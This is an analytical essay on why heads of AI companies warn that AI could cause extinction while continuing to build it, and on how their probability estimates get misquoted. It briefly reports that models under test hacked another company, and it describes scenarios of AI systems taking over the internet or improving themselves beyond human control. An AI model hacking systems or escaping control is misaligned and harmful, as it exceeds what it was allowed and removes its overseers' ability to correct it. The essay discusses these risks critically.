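# AI Leaders Who Warn of Catastrophe While Building AI: How to Judge Their Words and Conduct

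## AI leaders who warn and build, and the objection to them

Several heads of leading AI companies say publicly that the technology they build could cause a catastrophe and, in the worst case, kill everyone, yet they continue to build it. Many people who hear this object by asking why they are building it if it is so dangerous. The objection is fair, but it combines several different accusations, and a voter, journalist or lawmaker who has to judge a warning needs to separate them.

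A frontier AI company trains the most capable general AI models, which write, program, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves as "agents". OpenAI, under Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, under Dario Amodei, makes Claude. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they had doubts about how OpenAI handled safety, according to Euro.cz's *AI si zahrává s našimi životy, bez regulace může vyhubit lidstvo*. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk runs xAI. Meta, under Mark Zuckerberg, also trains such models, but Zuckerberg is not among the leaders who warn of catastrophe.

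These firms have a large financial stake in AI. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that its shares dipped below their first-day price the following week. On the day they dipped, Amodei said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, partly to limit AI systems' ability to develop more powerful ones without people.

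The warnings are about catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of a civilisation. Extinction is the worst case, but a pandemic designed with an AI system's help that killed a tenth of humanity would also be a catastrophe. An Associated Press explainer, ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), divides the scenarios into two kinds. In one, an AI system improves itself until it is superintelligent (more capable than the best human minds) and people lose control of it. In the other, a rogue state or criminal group uses AI to do enormous damage. Experts don't agree on how likely any of this is, or how soon it might happen.

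Many people in the field nevertheless state a p(doom), short for "probability of doom", which is their estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Each speaker decides what counts as doom and by what date, so two people who both say 10% may be talking about different events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that inside an AI laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can mean great uncertainty about something unprecedented, but to most people it sounds like Boeing's head of safety giving the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

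### The statement of May 2023

The best common record of the leaders' position is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. So did OpenAI's then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, two co-founders of xAI, and Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott. Many of the more than 350 signatories were academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. Leaders from Meta had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

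The sentence commits a signatory to little. It gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about, and it does not call on anyone to stop. A company head could sign it and start training a larger model the same day without contradicting it, though whether that would be responsible is a separate question. An open letter from two months earlier, which Musk and many others in the field had signed, did call for a pause.

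The signatories' motives came under suspicion the day the statement was released. The full headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), published that day, ends with the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy. But the fear predates any company with AI to sell. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning within the decade.

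Most heads of large technology companies do not talk this way. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a newsletter article from late 2024, collected their statements. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical". By 2024 he said only that nothing due in the next year came close to that kind of risk.

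Huang's and Zuckerberg's views had changed little by September 2026. Huang dismissed talk of a pause, Cyprus Mail reported, and Zuckerberg argued that each company should set its own pace. Both men also have commercial interests. Anyone who discounts Amodei's alarm because he sells AI should also discount the calm of Huang, who sells the chips.

### September 2026

For years the objection circulated mainly among people who follow AI closely, but then it spread to the general public within about a week. Events that summer had made people more receptive to it. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta soon admitted to hacks by their own systems.

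On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

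Coxon raised the objection himself. In his seven posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in full in Turkish, he says people commonly ask why anyone who really believed this would still be building. He gave a different answer for each company. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he said, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they were "locked in a race to get there first", a phrase that CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that Coxon considered this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from inside a private company.

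The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems act as people intend, known as alignment, replied in public that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that he thinks the risk from present models is low and fears what may come when AI systems improve themselves. The most widely shared quotations left out this qualification. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Benton has since quit too.

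Other researchers had resigned with much the same message and drawn a small fraction of the attention. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, argues that this resignation drew more because people who still worked at the company replied within hours to confirm what would otherwise have been one person's claim. That seems plausible, but we can't know how much attention it would have drawn without Hubinger's post.

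Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined in on 12 September with an essay that called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, as International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reported. He told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Altman and Musk backed the call, according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*. President Trump called the alarm a "hoax". Many commentators took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was then preparing to sell its shares. Lawmakers and investors now faced a question that Axios expressed as: "Why are we racing toward a technology its own builders believe could destroy us?"

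### Three charges inside one question

A person who puts the objection to Amodei or Altman may be making any of three charges.

The charge may be insincerity, meaning that the speaker does not believe the warning and gives it for some other reason, such as making the product look powerful. Because this is a claim about belief, the relevant evidence includes what the speaker says in private and what he said before he had a company to promote. Obsolete quotes an employee at one of the companies who had discussed the danger with the founders in private. Asked whether they took it seriously, the employee said it was usually "quite a genuine concern". This is weak evidence because it comes from one unnamed insider, but it is relevant because it draws on private conversations.

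Critics may argue that the warning is false because the leader who gives it does not believe it. But whether AI is dangerous does not depend on what he believes. If a company head would give the same warning whether or not the danger were real, because it helps sales, then his warning is no evidence either way. A listener who thought the chance of catastrophe was 5% before hearing him should still think it is 5% afterwards. She can also look at other evidence, such as the views of the academics who signed in 2023 and had no model to sell, or the record of what AI systems have done in tests.

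Critics may instead charge the speaker with recklessness, meaning that he believes the warning and is wrong to go on. An insincere speaker doesn't believe the warning, so a critic cannot accuse the same person of both over the same warning. Critics can still say "either he is lying or he is reckless", and often do, but that argument works only if they rule out every other possibility, including that he believes the warning and has a good reason to continue. Company heads usually say they continue because a less careful company would build the same thing anyway.

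An AI leader can be reckless even if the warning is false. Someone who lights fireworks for fun, thinking there is a one-in-ten chance they will burn down the street, has done wrong even if the street was never in danger. How much he is to blame depends mostly on what he believed and whether he had grounds for it.

Coxon's thread supports the charge of recklessness but not the charge of insincerity. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that this is "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press than they use in private. If he is right, the leaders have been understating their fear, which is roughly the opposite of the insincerity charge. Marks agreed with him on this point and said that the misgivings tend to grow with seniority. Coxon also accused his colleagues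 of recklessness, having watched them race on even though they understood the stakes.

The thread adds less evidence about whether AI will kill anyone than its audience may have supposed. Most of its force comes from Coxon's report of what his colleagues think, and colleagues can all be sincere and still be wrong. Hubinger's figure has the same limit. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the figure is a personal estimate, and Hubinger did not base it on any measurement.

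Coxon's value as a witness can also be disputed. He worked at both companies, but accounts of his time at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months, and he did not work on alignment. He left before his first Anthropic equity vested, which makes money an unlikely motive. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon feared AI long before he took either job, and that an organised ideological network helped him stage the resignation for the press. But Goertzel grants that the fear "seems heartfelt".

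Even if Goertzel is right about all of it, the staging would be weak evidence about sincerity, since a person who truly expects a disaster has every reason to want good publicity. It also would not make AI any safer. The history would matter, though, because if Coxon arrived already convinced, his fear did not come from what he saw at the companies and should count for less as evidence about AI.

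Observers who accept that the insiders are sincere still disagree about whether they are reckless. Stanciuc sees "not hypocrisy but a trap", in which everyone fears the risk and nobody can stop alone without handing the lead to whoever worries least. In contrast, paddo says Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing", and amounted to a way of keeping control. The disagreement depends on whether stopping alone would really do no good and on what else Amodei could have done, so more proof of his sincerity would not settle it.

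### The order in which to judge

A fair judge would first establish who said what, when, about which harm, over what period and on what conditions. Second-hand accounts are risky to rely on, even when they come from the people involved. Amodei told CNN that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible player and had aimed his criticism at the industry as a whole. The seven posts don't contain that praise, and they accuse Anthropic by name. Coxon may well have said it elsewhere, but a judge would want to know where.

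Before judging whether the company head is a hypocrite, we have to test their reason for continuing, which is that someone worse would otherwise build the same thing. Building a dangerous technology conflicts with fearing it only if holding back would have made the world safer, or if the builder had a duty to hold back regardless.

The next test is whether the company's spending, releases, promises and lobbying are what one would expect from people who believed their own warnings. Amodei has applied a similar test to his rivals, and it applies to him too. In the November remarks that Mills reported, he accused them of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

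It is only then worth asking what the conduct shows about the size of the risk. If a company head builds AI because he privately thinks the danger is small, his decision is some evidence that it is small, to the extent that his judgement is reliable. If he builds it because he expects a rival to do so anyway, his decision is almost no evidence of how dangerous AI is.

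## Recording exactly what was said

The morning after Hubinger's post, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened by saying three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI "could destroy humans this decade". The article quotes all three further down, but only Coxon's quotation matches that opening. He wrote "by the end of the decade", or about 2030. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Marks wrote "in the next few years", gave no number, and was talking about "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".

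Slips like this are easy to make and hard to undo once people start repeating them. The cure is dull. Before judging a warning, write down:

1. who spoke, and what job they held that day
2. the date
3. the event, in the speaker's own words
4. the probability, including any "maybe" or "more than"
5. the time horizon
6. any condition, such as "if nothing is regulated"
7. whom the speaker holds responsible

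A record of what a leader said should be based on the recording or the original text, and it should not fill in anything the speaker left out. Most of the errors described below come from someone guessing at what was missing.

### The statements and their originals

Altman's best-known warning dates from February 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. In a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He ranked the threat above others but put no probability on it. He thought some other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He expected the technology to arrive at some point and said it was hard to have a strong opinion on whether that was ten years away or a hundred. He wrote that "someone"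 would probably give a program a dangerous goal, without saying who.

Amodei has given at least three figures. Oreskovic (2023) quoted him in July 2023 as seeing a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". That October he gave the range that people still quote, 10 to 25%, on the Logan Bartlett Show podcast episode *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023). Within eleven days, Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quoted him describing it as the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The Bartlett episode's index lists "Will AI destroy humanity?" and "Probability of AI Catastrophe" as separate topics, more than half an hour apart.

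The third figure comes from a conference in Washington in September 2025. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when Amodei was asked for his p(doom), he said he hated the term but gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". These add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middling future, so he was probably speaking loosely.

Musk's 20% is the most poorly sourced entry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) says he put the risk that AI could destroy the world "as high as 20%", but gives no date or recording. Other compilers attribute figures from about 10% to 30% to him, also without dates. The record should list the 20% as hearsay until someone produces the original statement.

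Hassabis declined to put a number on the risk on a podcast in February 2024. He said that it was above zero and worth researching very carefully. Some lists record this as ">0%", which looks like an estimate but is compatible with almost any view.

Hubinger's statement is the easiest to check because he wrote it himself. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes it with its caveats, though it dates Coxon's thread to a Sunday instead of a Tuesday. GDN Online noted that Hubinger did not explain how AI would wipe people out.

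The statements from September 2026 are more urgent and contain fewer numbers. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that Amodei warned that a large group of AI bots might be able to seize control of the whole internet within a year, and that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". The only new figure came from Marcus Williams, an OpenAI safety researcher, who put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

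In the table, "none" means that the quoted words contain none.

| Speaker, role and date | Event | Probability | By when | Condition | Who is responsible | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, head of Y Combinator, Feb 2015 | End of humanity | None ("greatest threat") | None | Superhuman machine intelligence gets built | Nobody named | Own blog post |
| Amodei, head of Anthropic, Oct 2023 | Catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" | 10–25% | None | None | None | Podcast recording |
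| Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, Feb 2024 | "Doom", undefined | Above zero, no figure | None | None | None | Podcast recording |
| Amodei, head of Anthropic, Sept 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None | None | None | Filmed on stage |
| Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic, Sept 2026 | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Within a decade | None | Anthropic lacks a plan but is "trying its best" | Own post on X |
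| Williams, safety researcher at OpenAI, Sept 2026 | "The risk", apparently extinction | 70% | Unclear | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | None | Press report |
| Amodei, head of Anthropic, Sept 2026 | AI swarm able to take over the internet | None ("could") | Within a year | None | The whole industry must slow down | Press report |
| Altman, head of OpenAI, Sept 2026 | None | None | None | None | "We" | Press report |
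| Musk, role and date unknown | AI destroys the world | "As high as 20%" | None | None | None | Second-hand |

Only Hubinger's row has a clear event, a number and a date, and he does not run a company. No company head in the table has put a probability on human extinction by a stated year.

### How quotations go wrong

The most common error is to report a warning of catastrophe as a warning of extinction. In June 2025 Axios combined Amodei's 10 to 25% with Musk's figure and reported that the makers of AI see a "1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5, chance it wipes away our species". Amodei had spoken of civilisation, and the top of his range was one in four. Outlets also misreported his later 25%. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* said he meant threats to societal systems, badly misused AI and existential risks. Windows Central wrote of "AI dooming us all",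 although its article's URL ties the same 25% to job losses.

Extinction is one way for things to go really badly, so someone who puts the chance of things going really badly at 25% may put the chance of extinction anywhere from zero to 25%. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and, Axios reports, has now joined its board, put about 50% on humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put only about 20% on extinction.

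Another error is to attribute one person's view to someone else, or to the whole company. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", but on PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), a Wall Street Journal reporter paraphrased him as saying "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance". A moment later the presenter attributed "roughly 10 percent" to Coxon, naming the wrong speaker and dropping the "more than". NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* called Hubinger a "company official", and Briefly's *Shut It Down* called him a former employee, though he still worked there.

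Anthropic has no company estimate that Hubinger could have been reporting. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder, gave 0 to 10% in July 2025, two months before Amodei gave 25% for a more vaguely defined event. A journalist who wants to know what Amodei thinks of Hubinger's figure has to ask Amodei.

The entry in the responsibility column can also change between tellings. The Journal reporter who interviewed Coxon told PBS that Coxon "wasn't knocking Anthropic" and thought that no private company could do this safely. That is closer to Amodei's account of the criticism than to Coxon's own posts, so the posts and the interview should be separate entries.

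Conditions are especially easy to drop because the sentence still makes sense without them. Williams's 70% applies only to a world with no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he gave that world a 50% chance and put the risk at 10% otherwise. His overall estimate would then be half of 70% plus half of 10%, or 40%. The headline "OpenAI researcher sees 70% chance of doom" would overstate that estimate by 30 percentage points and leave out his view that governments could reduce the risk.

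Something similar may have happened to Geoffrey Hinton. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, compiles a *List of p(doom) values*. One draft describes his figure as the chance of extinction in the next 30 years "if unregulated". Another says 20 years and gives no condition. Hinton may have said both on different occasions, but a reader of the second draft would not know that the first included a condition.

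Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, was also quoted without a qualification he had made. He called himself optimistic but said that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", and added that the higher it gets, the more likely people are to rally against it. Axios included that last point in June 2025 but had dropped it by September, which made him sound much gloomier.

Some warnings are jokes. In June 2015 Altman told an audience that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime there would be great companies. The second half makes the remark a quip about start-ups, so anyone who enters "probably, most likely" as a probability above 50% has recorded a joke as a forecast. We may still learn something about Altman from it, since he found the subject fit for joking about, but not what odds he would have given if asked seriously.

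Careful writers make mistakes too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes Amodei's 2023 wording exactly, but introduces the 2015 line with "OpenAI's Sam Altman has called superintelligence" and gives no date in the sentence. A reader would naturally think he said it while running OpenAI.

### Whether the tone changed as the companies grew

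Altman's warnings softened for a while. TIME compares his 2015 statement with later wording from OpenAI, that a misaligned superintelligence "could cause grievous harm to the world", which stops short of extinction. In November 2023, six months after he signed the extinction statement, Altman told an interviewer that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*), and the only harm he singled out was to jobs. He wrote something similar in June 2025, according to *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s* (Jackson, 2025).

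So Altman talked less about the danger while, by his own account, the thing he had feared came closer. Commercial pressure would explain that, but so would an honest change of mind, since models like ChatGPT turned out to follow instructions better than many people had feared. It also matters what he was asked, because a blog post about prosperity and an answer about p(doom) are different kinds of statement. When an interviewer asked him directly about p(doom) in October 2025, he said the risk was big enough to take seriously. By September 2026 he was publicly alarmed again, even though his company had grown much bigger, so growth alone can't explain both changes.

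Amodei gave figures of 10–20%, then 10–25%, then 25%, but he described a different event each time, so the rise isn't evidence that he grew more afraid. Axios wrote that he had given 25% before, when that had been the top of a range.

Amodei's emphasis has changed more than his numbers. In 2024 he published a long optimistic essay because, as he later explained in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wanted to give people something inspiring to fight for. In July 2025 he went on a podcast to "fire back at those who call him a doomer", in the host's words, as transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). Seven weeks later he gave his 25% estimate.

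Amodei's January 2026 essay was darker. The Irish Times (2026) quoted his view that we were "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". But he also wrote that nothing in the essay was meant "to communicate certainty or even likelihood". The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei wrote of "autonomy" where he could have written "AI takeover", which gave people who would rather not listen an easy way to dismiss the warning. Fortune (2026) reported that in August Amodei said being honest about risks was right on the merits and, for public trust, "no worse than" ignoring them. His call for a slowdown came weeks before a share sale that, according to Axios, could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. His warnings became more urgent as the company grew, though he still tends to describe the worst outcome in softer words than Hubinger does.

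We have only scattered statements from Musk. Years before he founded xAI, he called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and gave $10 million to study it, according to the *Superintelligence FAQ*. In July 2025, just after xAI released Grok 4, he said that AI would "most likely" be good, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Fourteen months later he backed the slowdown. The 20% figure is undated, so it doesn't help show how his view changed. Hassabis's single refusal can't show a trend either.

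### What 10% in ten years means for one year

People often want a yearly figure, usually to set the risk beside that of a dam or a reactor. Take a 10% chance over ten years and assume that the risk is the same every year. Call the yearly risk r. Humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − r, and through all ten with probability (1 − r)¹⁰, which has to equal 90%. So:

r = 1 − 0.90^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

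A 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year if the risk is the same each year. Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is slightly too low, because humanity can face the risk in a later year only if it has survived the earlier ones.

Since Hubinger said "more than 10%", 1.05% is a minimum for his average year, but probably a poor guide to any particular year. He worries more about future systems than present ones, so most of the risk he estimates must fall towards the end of the ten years. If a 10% total risk were zero for the first five years and constant for the next five, it would be about 2.1% a year in those last five.

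The same calculation shows how much a wrong date can change the yearly risk. If the 10% is taken to cover only "this decade", meaning the four years and four months to the end of 2030, the yearly risk rises to about 2.4%. A figure with no date can't be converted to a yearly risk, a point that Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* makes about a 10% from a survey of researchers. Amodei didn't say what period his 25% covers. It would be 2.8% a year if he meant ten years and 0.6% if he meant fifty.

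Even after this arithmetic, Hubinger's 10% is a judgement of how worried he is, based on arguments and what he has seen of the models. We can check a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain by counting how often it rained on the days she gave that figure, but there is no comparable set of cases for human extinction. Others weigh the same things differently. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average answer for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a century was 14.4%, but the median was 5%, so a minority with high estimates pulled the average up. One person can also hold two figures. In June 2024 Hinton gave more than 50% as his own impression and 10 to 20% once he had taken other people's opinions into account.

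Axios called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". The claim that they can't be appraised seems too strong. We can't check Hubinger's 10% itself, but we can ask him what would make him raise or lower it, and we can check the steps that lead to it, starting with whether AI systems are beginning to improve themselves without people.

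## The reply that someone worse would build it

The replacement reply, that a less careful company would build the same thing anyway, is older than ChatGPT and was part of the case for founding OpenAI. People have meant different things by it, so this section begins with what they wrote.

### How the builders put it

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk to say he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Tom's Hardware quotes the email, which came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit to hold the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation", and the two launched OpenAI with others that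 December.

Altman doesn't explain in his email what was wrong with Google, but Musk thought that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, didn't take AI safety seriously enough. Musk has since given the same reply to explain his own conduct. Scher and colleagues paraphrase him as saying that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him.

Anthropic has worked out this reply in the most detail. *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, calls the decision to build a dangerous technology "a calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that ground to others. The company also concedes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It therefore defends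 its approach only as better than the alternative it expects.

An earlier statement, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), gives another reason, which is that safety research needs large models. Many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will also require large models. On this view, a safety laboratory that refused to train them would be studying the wrong models.

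Geoffrey Hinton put the reply more modestly. In 2023, after leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the risks, he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse": "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". The San Juan Daily Star's reprint of the interview also says that a part of him regretted his life's work. Fortune (2023) quotes him as finding it hard to see how anyone could keep bad actors from misusing AI. Hinton didn't claim that this "somebody else" would have been worse than he was. His version only reduces his share of the blame, and his calling it an excuse suggests that he didn't think it reduced it by much.

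In the version politicians hear most often, the worse builder is China. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Eight months earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".

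By November, Amodei's emphasis had changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He argues that because a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously". His argument is more hopeful than Altman's in 2015, and it relies much more on the claim that a careful builder changes the result.

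### What the reply has to assume

As a defence of building, the reply depends on four premises:

1. Somebody will build dangerously capable AI whether or not this company does.
2. Whoever would take this company's place is worse.
3. The company's presence improves the outcome.
4. The company's presence does not speed things up much.

Hinton was talking about his own guilt, so he needed only the claim that somebody else would have done it. A company that asks the public to accept its work as a safety measure needs all four claims. If its rivals are just as careful, it adds another builder without making AI safer. If it is more careful than they are but brings dangerous AI forward by years, the lost time may do more harm than its care prevents.

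The premises also need different kinds of evidence. A company can show its safety research, but neither the company nor its critics can show what would have happened if it had never existed.

### Whether somebody will build it anyway

The reply that someone worse would build it anyway works only if "anyway" means roughly "just as soon" rather than merely "eventually". If a company's withdrawal delayed dangerous AI by two years, somebody would still build it, but everyone else would have two more years to prepare. Altman's email was about whether anyone could stop AI altogether, not whether anyone could delay it.

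People have held back technologies before. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and nobody has since credibly reported a cloned human baby, although many laboratories could have tried. In 1974 leading biologists called a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed them under safety rules after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. After the scientist He Jiankui announced gene-edited babies in 2018, other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

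These cases show that "it can be done, so somebody will do it" is false as a general rule, but restraint doesn't always hold. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them.

AI is also harder to restrain than most of these. Companies already earn billions of dollars from it and armies want it, whereas no company was going to earn that much by cloning babies. AI is hard to monitor too, because a data centre training a more powerful model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares AI with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which covered tests in the atmosphere, outer space and under water but left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance.

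Supporters of a halt reply that inspectors could count the chips. Scher and colleagues point out that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers. They propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban the largest training runs and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices). Inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access to the chips, since satellites can't detect what a chip is doing. The proposal would also restrict some research, because better algorithms let people train a stronger model with the same chips.

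David Krueger, an AI researcher, made a similar argument in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, recorded on openparliament.ca. He said the company heads are scared of what they are building and would like something to defuse the race, but generally don't believe anything can. "I think that's the mistake", he said, and named chips as the place to intervene.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. This seems to me the central issue, because the claim that AI will be built anyway is mostly a forecast about politics, and the people who make it also influence the politics. In June 2015, while planning the new laboratory, Altman told Musk that it would be best to wait for the laboratory to "get going" before releasing a letter calling for regulation. He may have been right that the letter would carry more weight that way, but he had concluded that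 nobody could stop AI before trying very hard to find out whether anyone could.

Amodei's forecasts have changed too. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", and Zvi read the essay as, in effect, a commitment to keep racing. In September he wrote that the industry must slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposal within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express. Their endorsement doesn't mean that a slowdown will happen, and President Trump rejected the idea. Still, by autumn Amodei's main American rivals supported what he had called untenable in January. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, draws the more general lesson that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation changes what is profitable for companies to build.

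The premise is probably true in the sense that others would carry on if one company stopped tomorrow and nothing else changed. That is weaker than the claim that nobody can stop AI, and it is no reason to accept the conditions that make it true.

### A chain of companies founded on distrust

People founded three leading AI companies partly on the claim that a rival was worse, which gives us an unusual way to test it.

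Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Altman and Musk wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to it. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

OpenAI's founders soon began to distrust one another. In an email to Musk, co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman described his fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship" and said they shared it. They told Musk it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator himself. The quoted phrase is their description of Musk's fear, though Tom's Hardware attributes it to Musk.

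Musk used the threat from Google as an argument for taking control of OpenAI. He proposed to run it himself so that it could catch up (Hagy, 2023). According to OpenAI, he also tried to merge it into Tesla, which he called "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google" in an email quoted by Fortune (2024). He thought even Tesla had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google, though not zero. He left OpenAI when he failed to get control of it.

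In 2021, a group of OpenAI employees who doubted its approach to safety founded Anthropic. By 2023, Musk was complaining about what OpenAI had become (Fortune, 2023), and that year he founded xAI to compete with it. He registered xAI in the same month that he signed the open letter calling for a pause. That summer, Hagy observed that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build it for that reason.

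On the kinder reading of this history, each group of founders saw a real fault in an existing company and set out to correct it. Without them, Google might have had no serious rivals, with nobody in a position to set a safer example or tell the public what was going on inside. OpenAI's founders planned safeguards that an ordinary start-up would not have had. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

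The less kind reading is that the field went from one serious contender in 2014 to four by 2023, and each newcomer gave the rest a reason to hurry. The clearest evidence is the release of ChatGPT. Google had built a capable chatbot called LaMDA but kept it from the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and less than four months later Google opened its rival, Bard, to users. Google, the company OpenAI's founders had feared, had been releasing AI to the public more slowly than OpenAI, and it sped up because of OpenAI.

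I find the evidence that more companies have joined the race stronger than the evidence that its leaders are more careful. We can count the companies and date their releases, but the evidence of extra care comes mostly from what each company reports about itself. Both could be true, since Anthropic could be the most careful company in the field and still have sped the field up.

The chain also shows that companies using this reply could disagree about who is worse. Anthropic's founders thought OpenAI was not careful enough. If each company's leaders think the other company is less careful, at least one group is wrong. Both can still point to a third developer they consider worse, which may be why the argument so often turns to China.

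### China and the measured gap

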